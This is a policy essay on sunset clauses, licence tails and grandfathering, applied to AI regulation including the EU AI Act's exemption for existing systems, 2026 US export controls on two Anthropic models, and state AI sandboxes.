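Notice doesn't always help. A patient doing well on a drug with no substitute will still need it in six months, and a town will still produce sewage. In these cases, harm to third parties can justify more than a wind-down, but only for the people who depend on the product. American law already lets patients continue a drug authorized for an emergency if they started it before the emergency declaration ended, without keeping the drug on general sale. Colchicine shows the danger of withdrawing a product too early, because the FDA removed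 the cheap tablets while only one company had an approved version. A wind-down should last until people have a real alternative.

Other third parties have an interest in authorizations ending, such as drivers whose faces the toll company records and people who live downstream of a factory with a 32-year-old permit. Counting only the licence holder's customers will make nearly every tail look too short.

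Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if nobody acts. Legislators who choose a sunset have therefore already decided that the law will end if they don't act. A judge who keeps every licence in force because the lapse was an accident of deadlock overrides that decision.

Defenders of letting authorizations outlast their law can fairly reply that a legislature may let a law lapse even when a majority wants to renew it. Gersen notes that a renewal must clear the same procedural hurdles as a new law. Section 215, the business-records power, stayed lapsed after 2020 although each house had voted to renew it, so it would be odd to treat the lapse as a vote against the power.

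But deadlock also keeps permanent laws in force against the wishes of a majority. *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) gives the example of the 2002 act authorizing war in Iraq, which had no end date. In 2020 Congress voted to rule out its use against Iran, by 55 to 45 in the Senate and 227 to 186 in the House. President Trump vetoed the measure, and Congress could not override him. A deadlock always favors one side, and a sunset puts the burden of breaking it on the law's supporters. The third premise may justify a short extension while a renewal is under negotiation, but not one lasting years. It is also irrelevant when the legislature wrote the tail itself, as Congress did for Section 702, because the legislature then chose both the tail and the end date.

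### Reconsideration

The American constitution lets Congress fund an army for at most two years at a time. Gersen sets out two arguments Alexander Hamilton made for the rule in the *Federalist Papers*. Legislators would have to debate regularly whether the country still needed an army, and each debate would give the opposition a chance to warn the public.

In Lauenroth's modern version, a permanent power lets legislators avoid blame. They can leave it in place by doing nothing and let the President take responsibility for using it. In 2014 the United States began bombing the Islamic State (ISIS) under a 2001 authorization aimed at the people behind the September 11 attacks, and congressional leaders decided not to hold a vote on the new war. If the 2001 act had been due to expire that year, doing nothing would also have ended the legal basis for fighting al-Qaeda. Lauenroth thinks Congress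 would have had to vote, and would probably have rewritten the act to fit the new enemy.

The case against tails follows from this. Legislators feel pressure to act because something they care about will stop, and a tail that keeps it running for another year lets them wait another year.

One objection is that sunsets seldom produce the serious review that Hamilton hoped for, so a tail cannot undermine much. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Starting in 1976, about half the American states passed laws that would close agencies unless legislators renewed them after a review. Gersen reports that scholars disagree about whether the reviews made agencies more accountable, although a study of Tennessee found that agencies did get more scrutiny. The reviews were expensive, their benefits were uncertain, and the idea soon went out of fashion. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a thesis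 on the economics of expiring laws, describes legislators as having "simply rubber-stamped" most of the extensions.

Berman (2013) argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* that sunsets in security laws have done no better. Supporters expect Congress to review the law calmly at the expiry date, but she argues that they overestimate how much the crisis will have eased by then and underestimate the President's influence over counterterrorism policy. She also finds that legislators who worry about a harsh bill will vote for it if it has an end date, so the sunset helps to pass a law that it later fails to correct. Kysar (2011) likewise doubts that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

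Most of Section 215's history fits Berman's account. Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* notes that Congress renewed it seven times before Edward Snowden's disclosures, and concludes that the 2015 reform needed both the sunset and the leak. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* gives the sunset more credit, arguing that without a deadline the dispute over telephone records might have dragged on while the programme continued.

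*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (2017) summarizes Bar-Siman-Tov's study of temporary laws in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Temporary laws rose from 3.49 percent of all new laws in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. Bar-Siman-Tov found little support for the theory that legislators use them to experiment and regulate better. But most of them expired, contrary to the usual assumption that legislators renew them forever.

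So the evidence supports sunsets more as a way to end laws than to improve them. That weakens the objection, because a tail delays the ending whether or not anyone would have reviewed the law properly.

Review also seems to work better when somebody has the job of doing it. Texas has a permanent sunset commission, which in one recent round proposed 100 changes to statutes and issued 106 instructions to agency managers. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) puts the commission's total savings since 1985 at $1.1 billion, or $17 for each dollar spent on it. Savings are an incomplete measure of good review, since losing useful staff also saves an agency money, but the commission plainly does more than rubber-stamp. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* takes a similar view of COVID-19 laws, treating the quality of the review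 as central to whether a sunset works. Molloy (2021), in *Approach with Caution*, is wary of relying on sunsets as democratic safeguards in emergency legislation.

Three lapses fit the argument that a tail reduces the pressure on legislators to act. Bulk collection of telephone records had no tail in 2015, and Congress passed a new law the day after the old one lapsed. Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed, and nearly six months later Congress had settled nothing. The EU took almost four months to restore its message-scanning exemption, and most of the scanning continued in the meantime. But three cases are few, and their politics differed greatly. In 2026, for example, the dispute over the acting intelligence director would have slowed Congress with or without a tail.

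A clean stop is also rarer than the argument assumes. *After the sunset* (Fagan, 2013) challenges the usual view that a temporary law's effect ends on its expiry date. Some compliance never depended on enforcement, and organizations that have adapted to a law may keep behaving differently after it ends. The toll company, for example, will have trained staff to settle disputes with camera footage, and will look for other footage once the cameras are off. If *After the sunset* is right, legislators who add a tail are adding to an effect that would outlast the law anyway, and they should allow for both when they choose the end date.

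Licence holders may object that this pressure reduces legal certainty. Fernandes Da Silva Ranchordas (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary, because laws that never change stop matching the society they govern, which also reduces certainty in the long run. This is a good answer to people who oppose all sunset clauses, but it is less useful to a company that wants to know whether it can operate next month. Letting authorizations outlast the law until a published end date would tell the company this without making the law permanent.

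### Incumbents and the rush to apply

Grandfathering raises a different worry, because an exemption can last much longer than a tail. An old factory exempt from a new rule has lower costs than a new one that must obey it, so the exemption protects the older company from competition. Companies will hurry to qualify before the deadline, and afterwards they have a reason to keep the old equipment running.

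Shavell's 2008 article partly answers the complaint about competition. A new factory can build the required equipment into its design, while an old one may have to stop production and rebuild. Applying the new rule to both treats them alike on paper but costs the old one much more. That is a reason to exempt the old factory for as long as the extra cost is large compared with the extra harm. The argument doesn't answer the complaint of a company that paid to comply on time and then watched its rivals get an extension, as happened with European medical devices.

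Critics of grandfathering argue that companies will choose badly if they know they will be exempt from a later rule. Shavell replies that under a regulatory standard companies don't choose their equipment, because the regulator prescribes it. But companies do choose when to enter the business. He concedes that a company that would have waited might start early just to become exempt, and that this is generally bad for society.

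Long tails encourage the same behaviour, and Gersen's way of valuing a temporary law can be used to estimate how strongly. Suppose a permission is worth $1 million a year to a company, which values each year at 90 percent of the year before. If the law lasts three years, the permission is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or $2.71 million. If licences last two years and survive the law, a company that times its application to get a fresh licence on the last day gains two more years, worth $0.73 million and $0.66 million. This raises the total by about half, to about $4.1 million.

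### When an exemption is worth having

Whether to keep an old machine depends partly on arithmetic. Shavell imagines a company whose safety device, bought some years ago, keeps the risk of an accident at 7 percent. Regulators then learn that an accident would cause $700,000 of harm, and that a new $20,000 device would cut the risk to 5 percent.

If the company keeps the old device, the expected harm is 7 percent of $700,000, or $49,000. If it replaces the device, society bears the $20,000 cost plus expected harm of $35,000, a total of $55,000. Keeping the old device is cheaper, so the regulator should exempt the company. A new factory with no device should still have to buy the new one.

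The general rule is to require conversion when its net cost is lower than the expected harm it avoids. The net cost is the price of the new device plus the cost of switching, minus whatever the company saves on upkeep or gets for the old device. Shavell varies these amounts and shows that the decision to require conversion can easily change.

| Case | Harm from an accident | Net cost of converting | Expected harm avoided | Cheaper choice |
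|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $700,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 | Keep |
| The old device costs $9,000 to maintain | $700,000 | $11,000 | $14,000 | Convert |
| The old device would sell for $10,000 | $700,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | Convert |
| Worse accident, and a $22,000 device that cuts the risk to 4 percent | $900,000 | $22,000 | $27,000 | Convert |
| As above, but switching costs $8,000 | $900,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 | Keep |
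| As above, but building work cuts the switching cost to $1,000 | $900,000 | $23,000 | $27,000 | Convert |

A regulator rarely knows these figures for each company. If it works from an industry average, it will exempt some companies that could have converted cheaply and force others to convert when the cost exceeds the benefit.

The table covers a single period, but the length of an exemption matters just as much. If the period is a year, and we ignore interest and upkeep, the company in the starting case saves $20,000 once and causes $14,000 of extra expected harm each year, so the harm exceeds the saving after about 17 months. An exemption is therefore sensible for a machine that its owner will retire next year, but wasteful for one that will run for another ten years.

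For a factory with a long future, the only good reason to delay conversion is to make it cheaper. In the last two rows of the table, converting during planned building work saves $7,000. Each month of delay costs $2,250 in expected harm, so waiting for that work is worthwhile if it starts within about three months. A wind-down period makes economic sense because it likewise gives people time to stop or convert at a lower cost.

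### Old power plants

A famous American exemption had no end date. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970 and its later amendments, power plants built before 1970 did not have to meet the pollution standards for newer ones. An owner could lose the exemption by modifying the plant, but under the New Source Review programme this generally required a major modification that significantly increased emissions. Routine maintenance did not count as one.

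The results by the mid-2000s were discouraging. Shavell reports that power plants produced about two-thirds of the country's sulphur dioxide emissions, a quarter of its nitrogen oxides and two-fifths of its carbon dioxide. Many plants built before 1970 were still running, mostly on coal, and they produced most of the air pollution from power generation.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the exemption, because coal plants last a long time and some of these would have stayed open under any rule. Estimating that effect would require comparing similar plants with and without the exemption. The figures do show that an exemption from 1970 still covered much of the problem more than thirty years later. Over that time, old equipment became more expensive to maintain and pollution controls improved, and both trends strengthen the case for conversion. Shavell doubted that the savings in administration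 could justify an unlimited exemption, and proposed either a time limit or a requirement to show evidence for continuing it. Nash and Revesz had made similar criticisms in 2007.

The test for modifications also led to years of litigation between companies and the EPA over what counted as routine. The agency tried to set the limit at 20 percent of replacement cost, but a court struck down that rule in 2006. Shavell objected to the emissions test because an owner who rebuilds half a plant without increasing its pollution keeps the exemption, even though rebuilding is an ideal time to fit modern controls cheaply.

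Moving the line would not remove the problem. In Shavell's formal model, the exemption ends once spending on modifications passes a threshold, and some companies spend exactly up to it and stop. A factory might decide against building a staff canteen that its workers would value, because the spending would end its exemption and force it to replace the furnace.

Some exemptions can sensibly last forever. If a town decides that houses must stand 50 feet from the road, moving an existing house that stands at 30 feet would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the gain would mostly be a nicer view. Neither the cost nor the benefit changes much over time. Towns do make existing owners fence off dangerous sites and replace septic tanks with sewer connections, because these changes reduce real dangers at modest cost.

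### One date for everybody

These arguments allow for a tail, but a much shorter and plainer one than most legislators have created. Reliance and harm to third parties justify enough time to convert equipment, run down stock or find a substitute. They rarely justify more, except for the few people who have no substitute, and the exception can be limited to them. For legislators to reconsider the law, the activity must actually stop on a date they can foresee.

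All authorizations should therefore end on the same day, which the legislature sets when it passes the law. Officials could then no longer lengthen a tail by applying late, as they can under Section 702. In the $1 million permission example, a common six-month tail would raise the total from $2.71 million to about $3.1 million for every holder, no matter how late the licence was issued. The regulator would also need to keep its powers until that date, since people would still be exposed to the activity.

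The length remains a matter of judgment. People who think most lapses are accidents will want a year, so that legislators have time to settle their differences, while those who think a sunset is useful only because it threatens a stop will want a few weeks. The 2015 and 2026 lapses can't settle that disagreement, but both sides can measure the cost of converting. A review by a body like the Texas commission, begun well before the law expires, would also make an accidental lapse less likely.

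The Road Camera Act could have included such a rule, ending every licence on 31 August 2027, six months after the act expired. The toll company would then have lost the last fifteen months of its licence, but it would have known this when it applied and could have rented the cameras instead of buying them.

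## What current AI rules do with systems already approved or deployed

The AI rules now in force are less tidy than the revised Road Camera Act. The most detailed, the EU's AI Act, has no sunset clause. Its problem, as with European medical devices, is that strict rules are arriving while older systems are already in use. Some of those systems must comply by a deadline, and others may never have to.

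The act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems, which are either AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, policing and border control, or AI that works as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and toys. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

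### Systems already on the market

Article 111 covers systems that reached the market before the new rules applied. The omnibus rewrote one paragraph of the article and added another. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording together.

| Type of system | On the market before | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, for a listed use | 2 December 2027 | No date, unless its design changes significantly |
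| High-risk, in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | No date, unless its design changes significantly |
| High-risk, intended for public authorities | The same two dates | 2 August 2030 |
| AI in the EU's large border, visa and criminal-record databases | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose models, such as large language models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video (duty to mark their output) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

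Public authorities, the databases, general-purpose models and content generators all have published deadlines, but private-sector high-risk systems are grandfathered with no end date.

According to the preamble, the exemption also lets a company that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off keep selling the same type and model without certification, as long as the design stays the same. Because the exemption applies to the design, the company could sell ten thousand more copies after the cut-off. The exemption for American power plants built before 1970 was narrower because it applied to each existing plant and did not cover new ones.

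The omnibus also moved the cut-off for the exemption, which previously covered only high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The cut-off is now 16 months later for the listed uses and 24 months later for regulated products.

The act's outright bans have no exemption for older systems. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have covered systems designed to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making such images.

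The new text sets an ambiguous cut-off, "the date of application of Chapter III", because parts of that chapter apply from different dates, the earliest in August 2025. The cut-off is most sensibly read as the date on which the high-risk duties start for the type of system in question, and the preamble supports this reading. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the new start dates in one answer but keeps the old 2026 cut-off in another. It also lists the deadline for public authorities as 31 December 2030, almost five months later than the regulation does.

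### One hiring system, two dates

Suppose a company finishes software that ranks job applicants, which is one of the listed uses. It could sell the first copy to a supermarket chain on 2 November 2027, a month before the cut-off, or sell that same copy, unchanged, on 2 January 2028, a month after.

| Event | First sold 2 November 2027 | First sold 2 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | No high-risk duties | The company must first assess the system and meet all the high-risk requirements |
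| June 2029: the company sells the same version to a hotel group | Still exempt | The first assessment covers it |
| September 2029: a security patch | Still exempt | No new assessment |
| March 2030: the software starts scoring recorded interviews as well | The exemption ends and the company must comply in full | New assessment, unless the first one planned for this |
| 2 August 2030: deadline for public authorities | Applies if the company intended the system for them | The system already complies |

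Before the January sale, the company needs a risk management system, checks on its training data, automatic logs, technical documentation and a way for people to oversee the ranking. It must also register the system in an EU database. These requirements don't apply to the November system.

Article 111 exempts "operators", which include businesses that use a system as well as the company that sells it. The supermarket would therefore be exempt from the act's duties for employers who use such software. An applicant it rejects in 2035 could have weaker protection than one rejected by the hotel next door, because of a sale eight years earlier that neither applicant knew about. Data protection and discrimination law would still protect both. Exempt systems need not register, so nobody will be able to count them.

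The 2030 deadline for public authorities also depends on how the seller describes the system. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, the definition of "intended purpose" refers to the provider's instructions, sales material and documentation. If a provider markets its software only to private firms and a town council buys it anyway, the council could argue that it has no deadline.

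### Certificates, reassessment and emergencies

Neither version of the hiring system has a certificate that could expire. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44* limits certificates from notified bodies to four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products. Providers can apply to renew them for further periods of the same length, with a reassessment each time. But among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need a notified body, so the four-year limit is irrelevant to most of those uses. A company that sells hiring software assesses it in-house, and that assessment has no expiry date.

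The number of certificates for regulated products may also fall. *AI omnibus* (2026), a paper from the technology industry trade body DIGITALEUROPE, notes that the Commission has proposed moving medical devices to the part of the act where device law would govern them instead. The omnibus has already made the same change for machinery.

A self-assessed system needs a new assessment only after a *substantial modification*, meaning a change that was not foreseen or planned for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43, this duty applies even if the system stays with its current user. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count, including changes to a system that keeps learning after its sale. The company could retrain its ranking software every month for ten years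 on one assessment if it had described the retraining well enough in advance.

The test for exempt systems is worded differently, as "significant changes in their designs". The preamble to the original act treats this as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but a substantial modification is defined by comparison with the system's first assessment, which an exempt system never had. Device makers have had official examples of significant changes since 2020. A careful seller of exempt AI would keep a dated copy of the version it was selling at the cut-off, since it may later have to prove how little has changed.

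If a notified body closes, the act allows its certificates to stay valid for nine months, as long as another notified body takes responsibility in writing and completes a full assessment within that time. This extension covers the closure of a certifier rather than the expiry of the law.

Article 46, by contrast, allows a system onto the market before its assessment is complete. A national authority can authorize this for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life. After an earthquake, a country might want software that sorts emergency calls. The authorization is valid only in that country and for "a limited period" while the assessment continues. The article sets no maximum, so the length depends on how quickly the provider and the authorities finish the assessment, which they must do "without undue delay". The Supreme Court's reading of the 180-day shipping permit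 in *Pan-Atlantic* shows how long a temporary authorization can last.

In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system and apply for authorization afterwards. If their request is refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard all the results. The omnibus changed neither Article 44 nor Article 46. Nobody should need an Article 46 authorization before December 2027, because the high-risk requirements don't apply until then.

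### Is the exemption permanent?

Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, written during the omnibus negotiations, warned that delaying the rules without applying them to old systems could leave some of the most sensitive uses "permanently outside" the EU's oversight. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objected to the omnibus as a whole because it reopened key parts of the act before they had started to apply.

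The argument for exempting systems already in use is legal certainty. A company that released a lawful system in 2026 had no finished standards to follow, and many EU countries had not set up the authority that would judge it. Requiring the company to rebuild the system later would penalize it for delays that the EU and its members caused. The preamble to the omnibus justifies the new dates in a similar way, saying they give providers enough time and clarify the rules for systems already in use.

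The industry group DIGITALEUROPE wanted more certainty and asked legislators to put the clause on existing systems in the operative articles, not in the preamble. But the rule that one existing unit exempts the whole model stayed in the preamble, which guides courts but doesn't bind them. A company that plans to sell exempt copies in 2032 is relying on courts to follow that rule.

Legal certainty is a good argument for advance notice but a poor one for an indefinite exemption. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, and a fixed date provides at least as much certainty as an exemption that lasts until someone decides a change was significant. If four years' notice is enough for public bodies such as tax offices, it is hard to see why private companies such as supermarkets need longer.

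The best defence of these exemptions is that software changes much faster than power plants. Few companies would sell the same hiring tool untouched for five years, so most exemptions may end on their own as products are updated. That is plausible for products in active development, but less so for a system that a company sells once, earns maintenance fees on and has no wish to improve, which is the kind that most needs a second look. Nobody can measure this yet, because the first cut-off is a year away. Meanwhile, companies have a reason to sell at least one copy of each system by 1 December 2027 so that it qualifies for the exemption.

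### The June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models

The United States has no general federal licence for AI models. The closest equivalent is an executive order, which Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates to 2 June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Formally, then, there is no government approval that could expire or that a company could rely on. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework works.

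The government showed that it could stop a model without having approved it. On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an *is-informed letter* to Anthropic, which had just released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Such a letter tells one exporter that it needs a licence for particular goods or technology that it could previously export without one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on models, and on access to them, unprecedented.

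The letter covered every destination and every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government did not publish it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), so outsiders learned its terms from reporters. Accounts of its legal basis differ:

- The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) understood it to rest on § 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which deals with military-intelligence users.
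- HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* names a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technologies.

The regulation fits the reason Lutnick gave. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. The letter could have cited both provisions. In either case, the mandate was the 2018 act, which has no end date, so Commerce did not need an emergency declaration like those that kept export controls in force before 2018.

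The letter had no end date either. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, quotes the sentence imposing the licence requirement, which begins "Until further notice". Late the same day, Anthropic disabled the two models for everyone. The letter did not require it to cut off Americans, but the company presumably could not quickly tell which users were foreign. Existing customers had no wind-down period, whereas Samsung and SK Hynix had 120 days when Commerce withdrew the status of their Chinese plants.

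The government relaxed the controls in two steps.

1. In late June a second letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign staff, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Everybody else still needed a licence.
2. On 30 June Lutnick announced that the controls in the first letter "are withdrawn", in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

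The controls lasted 18 days. DW reported that Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. It isn't clear when, if ever, those commitments end.

Supporters of the letter could argue that it worked, since Commerce identified a risk, stopped the models within hours and let them return once it was satisfied. Speed matters if a foreign intelligence service might be using a model that night. But acting so quickly left no time to consider anyone else's interests. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. A hospital or bank that had built a service on Fable 5 had no notice and no promise of a return date.

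The withdrawal on 30 June returned Anthropic to needing no approval but did not grant it one, and Commerce could send another letter on any day. Anthropic could stop the models easily only because it runs them on computers it controls. If it had published the model files, a letter could have restricted its later actions but could not have switched off the copies already released.

### State programmes with an end date

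Some American states let companies test AI under relaxed rules for a limited time, in what regulators call a *sandbox*. Like the Road Camera Act, Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 is itself set to expire. It created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign a *regulatory mitigation agreement* with a company, for instance to reduce its possible fines while it tests a product. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended once for another 12. The legislature first set the act to end on 1 May 2025 and later moved the date to 1 July 2027.

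Suppose a company signs a 12-month agreement on 1 June 2027 for a chatbot that gives health advice. Unless the legislature extends the act again, it ends a month later, with eleven months left on the agreement. The repeal provision gives only a date and has no savings clause for agreements. The company could rely on Utah's general rule that a repeal does not affect accrued rights, which resembles the British rule, and a court might well accept that. But the office that signed the agreement, and that could end it if the chatbot gave dangerous advice, would have lost its legal basis.

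The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, lets each company in the state's sandbox test a system for up to 36 months, which the state can extend for good cause. Even a company admitted on the first day would have until the end of 2028. During the test, the attorney general and state agencies cannot punish the company for breaking a rule that the state has waived. When the test period ends, the waived rules apply again, and the act adds no wind-down period for the company or its customers.

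The EU's sandboxes have a clearer end because they come before a product goes on sale. A provider and the authority agree on a plan for a limited time, and the provider then needs the ordinary assessment before it can sell a high-risk system. Each country must now have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027.

Most of these rules state how long a permission lasts. Far fewer cover a system that is still running when the permission ends.

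| Permission | How long it lasts | Rule for systems still in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU certificate from a notified body | Up to four or five years, renewable | None |
| EU provider's own assessment | Until a substantial modification | New assessment required |
| EU emergency authorization | A limited period with no maximum | None |
| EU police use before authorization | Until the authority decides | If refused, stop at once and discard the results |
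| US voluntary framework | No approval to expire | None |
| Utah agreement | 12 months, plus one extension | None |
| Texas sandbox | 36 months, longer for good cause | Waived rules return, with no wind-down |

The gap for EU certificates will probably matter first. An airport that buys a certified face recognition system in 2028 could find in 2032 that the certificate has expired and the seller has gone out of business. The seller would have needed a new certificate to sell more copies, but Article 44 does not cover whether the airport must switch off the one it has.

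## Writing the end into a time-limited AI deployment licence

Legislators who license AI for a fixed time can avoid the airport's problem by deciding in advance what happens when the licence expires. A hypothetical case shows how much the wording matters.

Suppose a country permanently bans offering the most capable AI models to the public without a licence. A separate statute lets a regulator grant those licences, and it expires at midnight on 31 December 2028. On 1 March 2027 the regulator licenses a company to offer one model for 24 months, so the licence's last day is 28 February 2029. The model is *hosted*, meaning it runs on computers the company controls and customers send it requests over the internet.

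### Five possible last days

On paper the licence outlasts the statute by two months. The real last day depends on which rule the legislature wrote, or left a court to find:

1. The licence falls with the statute.
2. The licence runs to its term.
3. Every holder gets a 90-day wind-down period after the statute ends, whatever its licence provides.
4. A pending renewal keeps the old licence alive. The company applies on 31 December 2028, and the regulator takes 14 months to decide.
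5. Licences run to their term, and on 30 December 2028, the day before the sunset, the regulator replaces this one with a new 24-month licence.

| Rule | Last lawful day | Days after the statute ends | Who settled the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with the statute | 31 December 2028 | 0 | The legislature |
| Runs to its term | 28 February 2029 | 59 | The regulator, in March 2027 |
| 90-day wind-down | 31 March 2029 | 90 | The legislature |
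| Renewal pending for 14 months | 28 February 2030 | 424 | The company, by when it applied, and the regulator, by its speed |
| Reissued the day before the sunset | 29 December 2030 | 728 | The company and the regulator, in December 2028 |

The earliest and latest of the five dates are almost two years apart, and a member of the public could work out only two of them from the statute.

The wind-down here gives the company a month more than its licence did. If the legislature doesn't want that, it can limit the wind-down to 90 days or the time left on the licence, whichever is shorter, which would move the end date back to 28 February.

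Like the camera regulator in the same position, this regulator could no longer grant the licence, so it would spend 14 months on a pending renewal application that it could only refuse. The company also gains by applying later. If it had applied on 1 September 2028, the 14 months would have ended nearly four months sooner.

Utah avoids this in its AI sandbox. Under the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), a company must request an extension at least 30 days before its agreement ends, and the state's AI office must decide before the agreement's end date. The same law raised the maximum number of 12-month extensions from one to two, so an agreement can now last up to three years.

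### What the licence depends on

In the example, the ban is permanent and only the power to grant exceptions is temporary. If legislators had put the ban in the temporary statute too, it would also have ended on 31 December 2028, and from 1 January 2029 the company, like everyone else, could have run its model without a licence.

This choice also determines whether licence holders want the statute to lapse. If the ban is permanent, a lapse threatens their business, so they will lobby for renewal. A lapse under a temporary ban frees them from the rules, and a company that dislikes those rules only has to delay renewal until the statute expires. A permanent ban is safer if the worry is dangerous models, although it gives a lot of power to any minority that can block a renewal.

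Utah's sandbox temporarily relaxes permanent rules. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews routine prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. State licensing law would normally forbid this, but the agreement relaxes that law for 12 months. When the agreement ends, "the relief simply stops, and the rule applies as it did before," according to the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

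Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, the office may also require an amendment if a new law affects the agreement. If the parties cannot agree on one, the agreement ends "on the day the relevant law went into effect".

Under that wording, if the parties negotiated for six weeks after the change and then gave up, the agreement would have ended six weeks earlier, and Doctronic would have been renewing prescriptions without protection since then. A licence's end date should still be in the future when the holder learns of it.

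The next legal change may be the end of Utah's act, which could cut short the three new pilots that Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported in October. The companies running them would find it harder to claim an accrued right than Utah's general rule on repeals suggests, because the 2026 law denies participants any expectation of a property right and lets the office end an agreement for any reason.

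### Capping the tail and stopping late reissue

Suppose the statute provided that no licence could last more than 90 days after the statute itself expires. In the example, a licence that runs to its term would still end on 28 February 2029, but the pending renewal and the reissued licence would both end on 31 March instead. With a cap, drafters don't have to foresee every way of stretching a licence. But if the legislature renews the statute in April 2029, the company will already have shut down in March.

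A statute could also bar late reissue directly, for instance by forbidding new licences in its last six months, but this is cruder than a cap. A company whose model was ready in June 2028 would get a licence, while a rival that finished in August would have to wait for the next statute. Under a cap, the rival could get a licence at the end of August that expired on 31 March, and could decide for itself whether seven months of sales were worth the trouble.

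Late reissue is harder to police for AI than for cameras because AI companies keep releasing new versions. If each new approval starts a fresh 24-month term, a company can get more time without asking for it by releasing an update in December 2028. The statute should therefore give each new version the same end date as the version it replaces.

The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, does not say what happens to waivers still running when its programme ends. The bill would let companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules that hinder an AI product. The text in AGORA's collection of AI legislation, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), allows four two-year renewals, for a total of ten years. The official in charge must grant a renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its terms and cannot fix the breach. The programme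 ends 12 years after it starts, so a waiver granted on the last day would still have two years left on paper.

### Who may use the model during the tail

A tail is meant to let an activity finish, but a popular model may still be growing. If it has 2 million users when the statute ends and gains 5 percent a month, it will have about 2.3 million after a 90-day wind-down and nearly 6.5 million by the end of the reissued licence. Legislators can prevent that by limiting the tail to existing customers and permitted uses as of the day the statute ends. Someone who signs up in January 2029, after the statute has expired, can hardly claim to have relied on it.

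A freeze on individual accounts would be too strict, since a hospital that uses the model should be able to add a nurse it hires in February. Freezing the list of customer organisations instead would achieve most of the same benefit.

A freeze is easier to apply if the licence already releases the model in stages. In Doctronic's first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. Once 250 prescriptions in a group of medicines have been filled and the office approves, the AI can send renewals in that group straight to the pharmacist. A freeze would hold each group at the phase it had reached. In June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of American companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which calls the system involuntary preapproval. A licence could set out such stages openly,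 and a freeze would then apply to the list of approved companies.

### Which duties survive

The company should keep monitoring its model until the licence expires, but licences tend to omit the duties that fall due afterwards.

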